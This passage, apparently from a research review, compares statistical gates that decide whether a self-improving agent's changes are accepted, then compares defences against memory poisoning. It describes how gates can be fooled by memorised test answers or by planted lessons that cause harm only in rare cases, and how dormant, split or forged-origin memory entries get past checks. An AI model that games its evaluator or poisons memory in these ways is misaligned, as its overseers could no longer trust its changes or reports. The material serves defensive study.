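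In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it gave a very large gain. These are the averages over five runs:

| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | Share that didn't help | Share that did harm | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Keep if the score rose | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
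| 3 billion | Keep if the score rose | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

PACE found the one important edit in every run and accepted nothing else. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it accepted fewer unneeded edits than the simple rule, but both gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the simple rule sometimes accepted an edit that caused a large drop, and its results varied far more between runs. PACE's 20-point advantage here could still be chance, since there were only five runs.

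PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (1,712 problems instead of 2,080) because it stopped a comparison once the evidence was strong enough. A designer could probably save more evaluations by also stopping when the remaining tasks can no longer raise the stake to 20.

In this experiment, an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems led to the same decisions as PACE. Most of the benefit therefore came from requiring strong evidence from tasks that both versions attempted. PACE's betting method also allows testing to stop early.

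In the second experiment, no large gain was available, and the models answered with some randomness, as deployed agents usually do. Over three runs per model, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% didn't help. PACE accepted one edit in total across the three runs for each of the two smaller models, and none for the largest. Both edits were apparently false acceptances.

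The pointless edits reduced accuracy less than one might expect. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under the simple rule. The middle model lost 3.1 points on average, but its results varied too much between runs to be sure the loss was real. The largest model lost nothing. The pattern was similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on science questions.

A third experiment planted a smaller gain of about 18 points. The simple rule produced the better agent, capturing all 18 points even though 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful. PACE accepted no harmful edits but gained only 14 points.

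The size of the test set probably explains the shortfall. PACE needs at least eight wins with no losses, which is a measured gain of 20 points on 40 problems, so it can't accept anything smaller on that set. A true gain of 18 points would produce about seven more wins than losses on average, just short of what PACE needs. Few single changes improve a working agent that much.

PACE worked equally well when the experimenter changed the threshold from 10 to 100 or the test set from 20 to 80 problems. By the same arithmetic, this may not hold for smaller gains. The test used the 57-point gain, which yields about 11 more wins than losses even on 20 problems.

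### Larger models and larger test sets

Gao and colleagues ran PACE and the simple rule on two more capable models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The agents could edit their reasoning rules, memory, choice of evidence and workflow. In each of 30 rounds, each gate tested one candidate on up to 40 tasks. The researchers repeated every setting five times and measured real improvement on 300 separate tasks.

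| Task and model | Final gain, simple rule | Final gain, PACE | Real improvements accepted, simple rule | Real improvements accepted, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several articles, DeepSeek | 7.9 points | 10.2 points | 40% | 13% |
| Questions across several articles, Qwen | 20.7 points | 26.4 points | 58% | 16% |
| Reading with arithmetic, DeepSeek | 36.2 points | 29.7 points | 60% | 7% |
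| Reading with arithmetic, Qwen | 15.2 points | 13.2 points | 56% | 5% |
| Programming, DeepSeek | 33.9 points | 28.7 points | 51% | 5% |
| Programming, Qwen | 28.0 points | 26.2 points | 38% | 4% |

On average, 46% of the changes the simple rule accepted were not improvements, compared with about 1% for PACE. But PACE accepted only about 8% of the real improvements, while the simple rule accepted about half. Their final gains were still close, at 22.4 points for PACE and 23.6 for the simple rule.

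PACE could reject so many changes and still do well because the researchers had built obvious faults into the starting agents. One agent's instructions, for example, told it to answer every question with the first title it saw. One or two accepted changes could fix most of the damage. An agent without such faults would have mainly small improvements to find, and PACE would probably hold it back more. Some of the improvements counted as real may also have been luck, since 300 tasks are too few to measure small differences precisely.

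Agents using the simple rule were less stable. At some point in a run, their scores fell by an average of five points from an earlier level, while the scores of PACE's agents hardly fell. An owner who uses an agent while it is learning might prefer the steadier one, even if its final score is slightly lower.

With enough test data, an agent can test changes strictly and still learn almost as much. Sun and colleagues had a model improve a program that predicts types of forest cover, and compared the simple rule with an ordinary paired test at the 5% level. They describe the test as PACE-style, but it used a fixed number of examples and no betting. With 2,000 test examples, the program gained 7.0 points under the simple rule and 6.5 under the paired test. With 10,000, it gained 7.2 under both.

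In 30 runs with 2,000 examples, the paired test made four false acceptances out of about 190 acceptances, while the simple rule made 75 out of about 390. The paired test's 5% limit on errors applies to the worst case, in which a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. Many proposals are clearly worse, and a test rejects those nearly every time, which is why there were so few errors even though each run could involve up to 1,600 comparisons.

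Running a classification program on thousands of examples is quick, but an agent may need many minutes to make one software repair. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) designed a similar gate for changes to an agent's harness but left it out of the live coding experiments because the gate took too long to run.

### What the guarantee leaves out

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so the expected number of false acceptances can still grow with the number of candidates. The limit also assumes that a worthless candidate has at most an even chance of winning each untied task. That assumption can fail if the agent tailors its candidates to the test tasks. A candidate that has memorised the answers to eight problems the incumbent gets wrong can win eight times in a row and pass without being any better at new problems.

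*PACE* acknowledges this gap and treats it as an empirical question. Its experiments reused the same 40 problems without obvious trouble, but a short prompt edit has little room to store memorised answers, and an agent that can edit its memory or code has much more. Keeping the tasks hidden, as in a sealed audit, makes memorising them harder.

The paper's evidence comes from prompt edits to one family of small models, with three to five runs per setting. Gao and colleagues later extended this evidence to larger models and more kinds of edit, although they were promoting a rival gate.

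None of these experiments included an attacker. PACE offers no protection against a planted lesson that does well on the test tasks and causes harm only elsewhere.

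## What does strict checking cost over a long run of changes?

An agent that tests a hundred worthless changes with PACE may accept up to five of them on average, because the 5% limit applies to each change separately. To avoid accepting even one bad change over a long run, the owner has to make each test stricter. Stricter tests keep bad changes out, but in most experiments they also keep out many good ones. If the number of test tasks never grows, the agent may eventually stop accepting any changes.

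### One error budget for the whole run

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for agents whose results vary from run to run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, since revised) replaces the proof with a statistical test.

The owner first chooses an error budget $\delta$ for the agent's whole life, say 5%. The $k$-th test gets a share $\alpha_k$ of it, which limits the chance that this test accepts a change that doesn't improve the agent. The shares can't add up to more than $\delta$. The theorem then states that

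$$\Pr(\text{the gate ever accepts a non-improving change})\le\sum_k\alpha_k\le\delta.$$

The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each error. Later candidates may depend on earlier results, as long as each test's error limit still holds given everything that happened before it. In practice, the gate therefore needs fresh evidence after the agent has settled on a candidate.

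With a budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement and that the agent's true score therefore never falls. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gate will accept any changes.

A failed or interrupted test uses up its share of the budget like any other test, and restarting the agent must not reset the count. The agent also must not have permission to edit the evaluator or the record of the remaining budget.

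If the number of tests isn't known in advance, the shares have to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them still fit in the budget. One choice is $\alpha_k=6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$. The table illustrates what this would mean for PACE's betting test with a budget of 5%. It doesn't come from an experiment.

| Test | Allowed chance of error | Stake needed to accept | Straight wins needed | Logarithmic evidence, relative to the first test |
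|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 33 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 132 | 13 | 1.4 |
| 5th | 0.12% | 822 | 17 | 1.9 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 3,290 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | about 329,000 | 32 | 3.6 |

The tenth test needs about 2.3 times the logarithmic evidence of the first, so it needs about 2.3 times as many tasks to confirm the same gain. After that the requirement grows slowly. An owner with thousands of test tasks could meet it, but the billing agent fails only eight of its twenty old bugs. A candidate can therefore win at most eight times, and the gate would reject every candidate from the first test onward.

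An owner who knows there will be exactly ten tests can allow each a 0.5% chance of error. Each test then needs about 1.5 times as much evidence as the first test in the table. For runs with no fixed end, Sengupta uses shares proportional to $1/(k\log^2(k+1))$, which are larger than the $1/k^2$ shares from about the eighteenth test onward. A natural-looking version of that formula would produce shares that add up to 1.69 times the intended total.

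### What the budget bought in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on a program that estimates integrals. An automated proposer changed one setting of the program in each of 40 rounds, and the score was the share of 36 problems that the program solved accurately enough. These are averages over 2,000 runs:

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs that accepted a non-improving change | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
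|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check on eight problems | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Quick check, then a separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Quick check, then tests that share one 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The budget used 8.9 times as many evaluations as the quick check and raised the final score by about two points. It did no better than separate 5% tests. When the problems required more accurate answers, even the quick check made no errors, and all three rules ended with the same score.

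A second experiment used simulated changes with known effects. With separate 5% tests, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs accepted at least one non-improving change, and the shared budget reduced this to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes that had no effect. With the shared budget, the agent also did more testing and finished with a lower score in all four settings.

The drop in final score depended on the size of the available gains. When the best changes were large, the budget gate accepted 5.0 good changes per run instead of 5.4, and the final score was about 4% lower. When the best changes were small, the gate accepted 0.32 good changes per run instead of 1.30, and the agent made only a quarter as much progress.

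A separate calculation shows why small gains are affected most. Suppose a candidate wins 55% of its comparisons and the gate can make at most 512 of them. A test with a 5% error limit accepts this candidate 28.7% of the time. If successive tests share an error budget, with the $k$th test's share proportional to $1/[k(k+1)]$, the tenth test accepts it only 4.6% of the time. The test used here is not especially good at detecting such a small gain, but even the best possible test with the tenth test's error limit and 512 comparisons would accept the candidate at most 14.6% of the time.

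Wu and colleagues rely on only one of their runs on real learning systems, in which the gate judged two changes to the training of an image classifier. The first change lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In 25,000 comparisons, the resulting model was right and the current model wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times. The gate accepted the change, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%.

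The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. It was only 0.04 points better than the current model on the separate images, so rejecting it gave up very little improvement. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues treat their other runs on learning systems as exploratory, partly because some of the plotted results didn't support the reported acceptances.

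### When the gate stops accepting anything

If the number of test tasks stays fixed while the error shares keep shrinking, eventually even a perfect candidate can't pass. Suppose the billing agent couldn't repair any of twenty test bugs, and a candidate repaired them all. Under PACE's usual bet, the stake would reach 3,325, which is just enough to pass on the tenth attempt in the illustration, but the eleventh requires 3,981. A bolder bet would let candidates pass on later attempts, but no valid test that relies on twenty win-or-lose comparisons could accept anything after the 178th.

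Wu and colleagues prove a more general version. If every test uses at most a fixed number of fresh win-or-lose observations, and the shares add up to a finite budget, then the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. The agent therefore eventually stops changing, even if it keeps finding improvements. With 512 observations per test, the theorem's limit on the number of acceptances is far too large to help predict when this will happen. The owner can avoid the problem by gathering more evidence for later tests. Starting a new budget would also allow the agent to change again, but it would void the original guarantee.

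Agents can get stuck much sooner than that. Gao and colleagues compared gates on question answering and programming, including two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. Each evaluated about 900 candidates. One accepted none and the other accepted three.

The shared budget probably explains only part of the rejections. One version used a Hoeffding test, which allows for the most erratic results possible. On 40 tasks, the form of the test given by Wu and colleagues requires a measured gain of 39 points at the 5% level, or 57 points if thirty tests share the budget equally. PACE requires 20 points on the same number of tasks. A Hoeffding test would therefore have rejected most improvements even without a shared budget.

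Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, applies a less demanding standard. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, so an agent that has accepted many good changes can accept an occasional bad one and stay within the limit. If the agent has already accepted nine good changes and the tenth is bad, only a tenth of its changes are bad. A test under TRUST therefore uses only $\alpha/(R+1)$ of the budget, where $R$ is the number of changes accepted so far, so each acceptance reduces the amount that later tests use.

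| Gate | Average final gain | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if the score rose | 23.6 points | 46% | about 50% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | about 1% | about 8% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 3% | about 14% |

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues set its budget to 30% and counted a change as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least ten points, so under the guarantee alone, nearly a third of the changes might be that harmful. The gate also uses a language model to decide which candidates should get more of the budget. The researchers tested this in only one setting, where it raised the final score by about one point, which could be chance.

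### Using the same tasks again

Setting a budget by the number of tests alone requires fresh evidence for each test, but most agents reuse their test tasks. Sun and colleagues account for this reuse with a gate called REUSE, in which the agent learns only which candidate, if any, the gate accepted. The test tasks can then influence the agent only through the history of these decisions, so the gate divides its budget among all possible histories.

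Suppose the agent proposes one candidate per round. Before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways in which the gate could have accepted exactly $p$ candidates. REUSE therefore allows the test in round $t$ an error of

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

With a 5% budget, the first test may err with probability 1.25%. In round ten, after three acceptances, there are 84 possible histories and the limit is about one in 3.7 million. If 15% of the results are untied and there are 2,000 test examples, the smallest gain that the gate can reliably detect rises from about 2.8 points to 4.9. (This is a calculation from their formula, not an experimental result.)

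In experiments on predicting forest cover, none of REUSE's acceptances were false, compared with up to 20.7% for other methods, and its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best other method's. But those experiments had thousands of test examples. With twenty bugs, REUSE would be even more restrictive than the budget in the illustration.

The owner can instead limit how complicated the agent may become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin ask in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) when an agent that changes its own way of learning can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples. An agent learns reliably, in their sense, if enough examples will bring it close to the best predictor available to it, whatever the distribution of the data.

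They prove that this guarantee survives if and only if the capacity of everything the agent can turn itself into has a fixed limit. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the available predictors can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. An agent with unlimited capacity can fit any set of examples perfectly, including their errors, without learning anything that applies to new ones.

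The billing agent could do this by adding a special case to its code for every invoice in its tests. Each special case would raise its test score, but the agent could still be useless for the next customer. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the number of training examples.

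The cap also rules out some good changes that need a more complicated agent than the data can support. Because the theorem concerns the worst possible data, an agent that exceeds the cap may still do well on its actual tasks, though it loses the guarantee. It would also be hard to calculate a useful capacity for an agent that can write arbitrary code.

### Repairs must outweigh possible damage

A gate can also be too strict because of how it treats tasks that the agent already solves. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, divide the effect of a change into two parts. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, and let $L$ be how much the change raises the overall score through tasks the agent currently fails. If results on the solved tasks change by at most $\delta$ on average (here $\delta$ is no longer an error budget), then

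$$\text{overall gain}\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\,\delta.$$

For example, suppose the billing agent fails 40% of its tasks and a new tool fixes a quarter of those, which adds 10 points to its success rate. If the allowed change on solved tasks is 10%, the tool can lower the rate by at most 6 points there. The overall gain is therefore at least 4 points, so the owner can safely adopt the tool.

All these quantities are estimates in practice, so Cai and colleagues add margins of error $\varepsilon_L$, $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_Z$. Their Two-Gate rule accepts a candidate if the estimated gain on failed tasks is at least $\tau$, the estimated change on solved tasks is at most $\delta$, and

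$$\tau-\varepsilon_L-(1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D)>0.$$

The guardrail by Wang and colleagues is a different rule, also called Two-Gate. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 points and the three margins are 3, 5 and 2 points. The left side is 10 − 3 − 0.62 × 15, or −2.3 points, so the gate rejects the tool that looked safe earlier. If the rule's conditions hold at every step and the error probabilities of all the steps together stay within one budget, the guaranteed gains add up over the run.

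The Two-Gate rule creates a performance ceiling, because it counts the whole allowed change on solved tasks as a loss even if the candidate damages nothing. Once the agent is good enough, the remaining failures are worth less than this imaginary loss. If $J$ is the agent's current score and $\varepsilon_\Sigma$ combines the measurement errors, the rule can accept a further change only while

$$J<1-(1-Z)\,\delta-\varepsilon_\Sigma.$$

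For an agent that either passes or fails each task, an allowed change of 10% puts the ceiling at about 91% even with perfect measurement, and the ceiling falls to about 86% with a combined error of five points. The owner can raise the ceiling by allowing less change, but then more candidates fail the second gate. The rule also counts improvements on already solved tasks as change, so a candidate that makes an unreliable success more reliable uses some of its allowance.

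Cai and colleagues' second rule, Measured-margin, subtracts the candidate's measured loss on solved tasks, plus a margin of error. Suppose the agent already solves 95% of its tasks and a candidate repairs two-fifths of the remaining failures without breaking anything, a gain of two points. The Two-Gate rule subtracts 9.5 points for possible losses, which is more than any candidate could gain. The Measured-margin rule accepts the candidate if the total allowance for error is below two points.

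Keeping the allowance that small takes many runs. Cai and colleagues prove a lower limit for any validation procedure that accepts a non-improving candidate at most one time in eight and a good one at least half the time. If $u$ is the gap between the agent's score and a perfect score, then for the hardest cases the procedure needs on average at least

$$\frac{Z}{10u}$$

runs of the candidate when the candidate is in fact worse. (The limit applies when $u$ is at most half of $Z$, which is possible if failed tasks still earn partial credit.)

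The constant is very loose, so the formula's exact output is not suitable for planning. With a failure rate of 20% and a gap of two points, for example, it gives a single run. The more important result is that the limit doubles whenever the gap halves.

PACE's arithmetic gives a more realistic estimate of how much testing is needed. A candidate that breaks nothing needs eight wins, which takes about 800 tasks if it improves the agent by one point and 1,600 if it improves it by half a point. Halving the gain doubles the number of tasks here, rather than quadrupling it as in the previous section, because a candidate that only repairs failures also has fewer untied tasks as the gain shrinks. Cai and colleagues prove that their second rule works for an evaluation design that requires far more testing, since the number of tasks and the number of repeats per task both grow roughly as $1/u^2$.

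### Two acceptances out of 288

Cai and colleagues tested how often strict validation misses promising changes on DS-1000, a set of Python data-science problems. They generated 288 changes to an agent's harness, 96 by each of three methods. A change met their target if it added at least five points through tasks the agent had failed and altered results on tasks it had solved by no more than 50% on average. The validation gate tested each change on 48 tasks, and the researchers then estimated its real effect from three fresh runs on each of 56 other tasks.

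| How the agent produced changes | Met the target by the audit's estimate | 90% interval | Passed validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39% | 14% to 65% | 2 of 96 |
| By revising without seeing results | 26% | 3% to 48% | 0 of 96 |
| By revising after seeing results | 34% | 13% to 56% | 0 of 96 |

About 95 changes appeared to meet the target, and the gate accepted two of them. The intervals are so wide that the number that truly met it could be much lower. Some must also have met it by luck, since five points is less than three tasks out of 56.

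A change could also meet the target without improving the agent overall. An agent could gain five points on failed tasks and lose far more on solved ones while staying within the 50% limit. Under Cai and colleagues' inequality, the target guarantees an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the gate rejected 93 good changes.

The study does show that the gate rejected one useful change. The researchers reran the three rejected changes with the strongest audit results, and for one, the new runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks, with 95% confidence. On the gate's 48 tasks, that change's estimated gain from failed tasks was 14.6 points, equivalent to seven extra successes. The gate rejected it because the lower end of the margin of error was 3.8 points, below the required 5. More validation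 tasks would have narrowed that margin.

### Certificates for a coding agent

Sengupta's coding agent, SEA, keeps its language model fixed, and most of the updates it learns must pass a statistical test. Each round produces a certificate that records the decision and how much of the error budget it used. The tests are anytime-valid, so the system can check the results any number of times, as in PACE.

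Sengupta tested SEA on 52 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs with known tests. In the control runs, the agent had the same surrounding software but none of the learning methods. The full system solved 34 tasks with GPT-5.5 and 28 with GLM 5.2, while the control solved 29 and 24, respectively.

These gains of five and four tasks come from single runs, and another result suggests that luck alone could produce differences this large. When Sengupta ran the gate for harness changes alone, it accepted no changes, so the agent worked exactly like the control. The agent still solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control and two more than the full system.

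The full system ran without that gate because one round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for the main learning methods combined. Sengupta attributes most of the improvement to methods that choose a general strategy for the agent and let it write tests from the bug report. The gains are therefore weak evidence on whether strict checking of harness changes helps. Sengupta also leaves open whether the certificates' error limits hold when the agent's own changes affect the data it learns from.

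The gates can only select from behaviour the fixed model can already produce. On ten of the 52 tasks, every version of the GPT-5.5 agent failed, so the gates had no successful behaviour to select. Changing the model made a larger difference than any of the learning methods did. The simple agent solved 18 tasks with the weakest model and 28 with GPT-5.5.

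## Do checks on what enters memory stop poisoning, and what do they cost in normal use?

The gates described so far test whether a change improves the agent's overall results, so a planted lesson can pass if it does harm only in a rare situation. Designers have therefore built checks that inspect each entry before the agent stores it. In the largest comparison, the best defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 63% to 11%. These checks had only minor drawbacks in the one careful test of everyday use, but that test used long conversations rather than lessons an agent had drawn from its own work.

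### Why an average score misses rare harm

Suppose a planted lesson makes the billing agent misdirect payments meant for one supplier, which appears in 1% of its tasks. If the owner draws 20 held-out tasks at random, there is an 82% chance that none involves that supplier. The owner would need about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of including the supplier at least once, and about 3,000 if the supplier appeared in one task per thousand. Even then, one failure in 300 tasks would lower the score by only a third of a percentage point, which the owner couldn't distinguish from random variation.

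More tasks don't help if the lesson also contains good advice. Let the lesson raise the success rate by $g$ on ordinary tasks and lower it by $h$ in the attacker's situation, which makes up a share $q$ of all tasks. The average change is

$$(1-q)\,g-q\,h.$$

If the lesson adds 2 points on ordinary tasks and always fails for the one supplier, the average still rises by about one point. Even a gate with unlimited tasks and perfect measurement would accept this lesson, because it raises the score. But the score counts a misdirected payment as one failed task, the same as a misspelled name on an invoice.

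The owner could give payments more weight or add held-out tasks about them, but would have to guess which situation an attacker would pick. A check on the memory entry itself can work even if that situation never comes up in testing.

### What a check can use before storage

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) compared twelve defences on 1,227 test cases. In each case, the agent starts with correct background memories and then receives one or more planted entries through a user's message, a tool's output or another agent. Later it gets a request that those entries could affect. The attack succeeds if the agent's answer matches the attacker's target. The researchers ran every case on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash, with three ways of organising memory.

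The planted content took three forms. Some entries were openly wrong. Some attacks split a false conclusion across several entries that each looked reasonable. Other entries, like the payment rule above, had no effect until a later request met some condition.

A check that runs before an entry is stored can use the entry, a label for its source, and what memory already contains. It can't use the later request or, when a false conclusion arrives in pieces, the pieces that haven't arrived yet.

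The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against some of the defences:

| Defence | Information it uses | Openly wrong entry | Split across entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Scanner for injected instructions | The text | 13% | 30% | 35% |
| Filter for unusual text | The text | 50% | 45% | 69% |
| Language model as judge | The text, its source and a summary of memory | 12% | 22% | 19% |
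| Novelty filter | The text and existing memory | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Consistency check | The text and existing memory | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Consistency and novelty checks, plus lower ranking for less trusted sources | All of these | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Dormant entries had the highest success rate under 11 of the 12 defences, but they were also the most effective when there was no defence. In proportion, nine of the defences did least against split attacks. The consistency check, for example, prevented 89% of the attacks with openly wrong entries, 64% of those with dormant entries and 56% of the split ones. (These percentages are a separate calculation from the paper's results.)

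The attack success rate can be low even when the check lets poisoned entries into memory. On average, the defences that act before storage blocked only 40% of the openly wrong entries. In many other cases, the agent stored the entry but never retrieved it, or retrieved it without being influenced by it.

All these rates are probably somewhat too high. A program scored the answers by comparing their words with the correct answer and the attacker's target. When people reviewed a sample, they judged that about a quarter of the answers the program had counted as successful attacks were ambiguous. This should affect comparisons between defences less, since the same program scored them all.

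### Scanning the text

The instruction scanner in the table is PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta that detects attempts to give a model unauthorised instructions. It stopped most of the openly wrong entries. It did worse against dormant entries, which can look like ordinary office rules.

The language model acting as judge did better than the scanner on dormant entries, although it was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. Unlike the scanner, it also received the source and a summary of existing memory. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge did better because of this extra information or because of its broader instructions.

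The filter for unusual text shows that a scan can reject useful entries and still admit poisoned ones. It used a language model to measure how surprising each entry was and rejected the most surprising ones. This lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks from 94% to 61%, but the attack success rate only from 63% to 59%. Technical notes scored as surprising because they are full of web addresses, computer names and settings, whereas the planted entries were fluent English. Gao and colleagues included the filter as a diagnostic, not as a practical defence. A version that also measured how far an entry departed from existing memory did much better.

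Scanning for instructions may work less well for a self-improving agent than for a chat assistant. A chat assistant mostly stores facts, such as a user's birthday, so an instruction stands out. The billing agent's useful lessons are nearly all instructions, such as "run the test again if it fails around midnight". A scanner strict enough to block every planted instruction could easily block these lessons too.

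### Asking where an entry came from

A source rule relies on a label such as "the owner", "a tool" or "an unverified website". *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tested such a rule against unreliable sources rather than attackers. Its gate scores each new fact on its source's reputation and verification status, and on how different the fact is from those already in memory. Facts that score above a threshold enter memory, and the rest go into an archive that the agent doesn't normally search.

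The first test mixed 10 correct facts with 40 plausible false ones. With all 50 in memory, the model answered 13% of questions correctly. With the gate, which admitted 12 to 14 of the 50, it answered every question correctly. A larger test used 73 facts from Wikipedia and 292 false statements about the same subjects. The gate admitted all 73 facts and between 29 and 37 of the false statements, and accuracy rose from 85% to 98%.

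The gate helped most when the model had no relevant knowledge from training. In a test with invented drug measurements and eight false facts for each true one, the gate raised accuracy from 32% to 97%. This probably matters for agents that learn from their own work, because they need facts that no model learned in training, such as the quirks of one company's billing software.

But the results depend heavily on the source labels. In the first test, the designers gave good labels to the true facts and bad labels to the false ones. When they removed the verification status from the Wikipedia test, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the gate still had the sources' reputations. In the small test, a gate that used only the difference from existing memory reached 58%.

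Zahn and Chana also tested what happens when trusted sources are sometimes wrong. Accuracy fell from 98% to 78% when 5% of the trusted sources were wrong, and to 52% when 20% were. Each figure rests on about 50 questions, so the exact drops are uncertain. But a gate that relies on the source will admit any false fact from a trusted source.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested provenance against deliberate poisoning. Their system, CURATOR, manages memory for small language models that run on robots and other devices with little storage. It gives each entry the score

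$$\rho=\frac{V-\lambda H}{b},$$

where $V$ estimates how much the entry will help with later tasks, $H$ is its risk of doing harm, $b$ is its size in bytes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the risk counts. Part of $H$ is a provenance term, which depends on where the entry came from, how often it recurs across sessions, and whether it resembles an injected instruction. CURATOR admits an entry from another agent only if its score is high enough.

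With four planted entries per run, the attack succeeded 75% of the time when the agent kept every entry and never when CURATOR managed the memory. Removing only the provenance term returned the attack success rate to 75%, while task accuracy stayed at about 60%. The usefulness estimate gave no protection because the attackers wrote their entries to look useful.

The choice of $\lambda$ trades safety against learning. In this test, the attack stopped working once $\lambda$ reached 1, and accuracy began to fall above 4 because CURATOR then discarded useful entries as well. This left a fairly wide range of settings that blocked the attack without lowering accuracy.

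The test has two weaknesses. The provenance term includes a scan for instructions, so removing it removes two checks. The standard attack also did not disguise where its entries came from. When attackers forged the origin so that entries looked like the agent's own work, they succeeded up to 30% of the time with fifteen planted entries, which is still much lower than the rate of nearly 80% without the provenance term.

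An agent can also hide an entry's origin without forging anything. In the earlier example, the billing agent turned an outsider's comment about the due-date test into its own note. If the system records only who wrote the note, the note counts as the agent's own experience. The system also has to record what the agent was reading when it wrote the note, and treat the note as no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy source.

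That rule could block most learning. The billing agent learns from test results, customers' emails, documentation and issue trackers, so nearly all of its lessons come partly from text that someone else wrote. A designer would need several levels of trust rather than a ban on everything from outside.

### Comparing an entry with existing memory

The consistency check by Gao and colleagues compares each new entry with trusted entries already in memory. Its risk score is

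$$r=0.45\,a+0.35\,s+0.20\,u,$$

where $a$ measures the overlap in wording, $s$ indicates a mismatch in something like an email address, and $u$ indicates words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the entry if the highest score against any trusted entry exceeds 0.58.

Suppose one of the company's customers moves its accounts department to a new email address, and the owner tells the agent to replace the old one. If half the words match the existing entry, the score is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.20, or 0.775 (treating $s$ and $u$ as either 0 or 1), and the check rejects the update. A fraudulent change of address in the same words would get the same score. The check can detect that two entries conflict but not which one is true, so in effect it keeps the older one.

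Keeping the older entry when two conflict works well in MemPoison because the correct memories always arrive first. If a planted entry came first and the system treated it as trusted, the check would reject later corrections. The check also has little to compare a new entry against when memory doesn't cover the situation it describes, which may be why it did worse against dormant entries.

A less direct comparison can fail completely. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate for a memory shared by three agents that debate questions about long conversations. Each record in the memory links a subject to an object, as in "Acme's contact is Tom". The gate scores a new record by whether its subject and object already appear in memory, how closely existing records connect them, and whether they suit the kind of relation the record states. It then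 adjusts the score for the writer's credibility and for contradictions.

The experimenters planted 122 false records. Each contradicted a true record by replacing its object with another of the same type from elsewhere in the same data. The gate rejected none of them. After the experimenters made three repairs to the gate, it rejected three of the false records.

The gate failed because it gave higher scores to records that named something already in memory. Suppose Acme's real contact is Rosa, who isn't in memory yet, and a false record names Tom, who is already there as another customer's contact. The false record then scores higher than the true one. In the experiment, memory already contained the object of every false record, but only 53% of the objects in the correct answers.

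Khan and colleagues conclude that the useful information comes from comparing a new record directly with the existing record about the same thing. Gao and colleagues' results support this, since their consistency check makes that kind of comparison and was among the best single defences. Khan and colleagues found it more effective to show the debating agents both conflicting records, which moves the check from before storage to retrieval.

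Their gate also made the agents' answers worse when the agents could retrieve the conflicting records. It lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful attacks rose from seven to nine out of 122, which could easily be chance. The gate could also mark older records as out of date when newer ones contradicted them. It did this 123 times but made only three rejections, and some of the records it marked as out of date were true.

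Designers disagree about whether checks should favor unfamiliar entries. Zahn and Chana's gate gives new facts a higher score if they differ from existing memory, Gao and colleagues' novelty filter rejects entries that differ too much, and Khan and colleagues' gate prefers familiar names. None of the three measures worked well alone. Both true lessons and false ones written by an attacker can be surprising or unsurprising.

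### Waiting for several sources to agree

A consensus check needs more than one piece of evidence about the same question. These can be memories, outside sources, or different models' opinions, as in the voting system described earlier.

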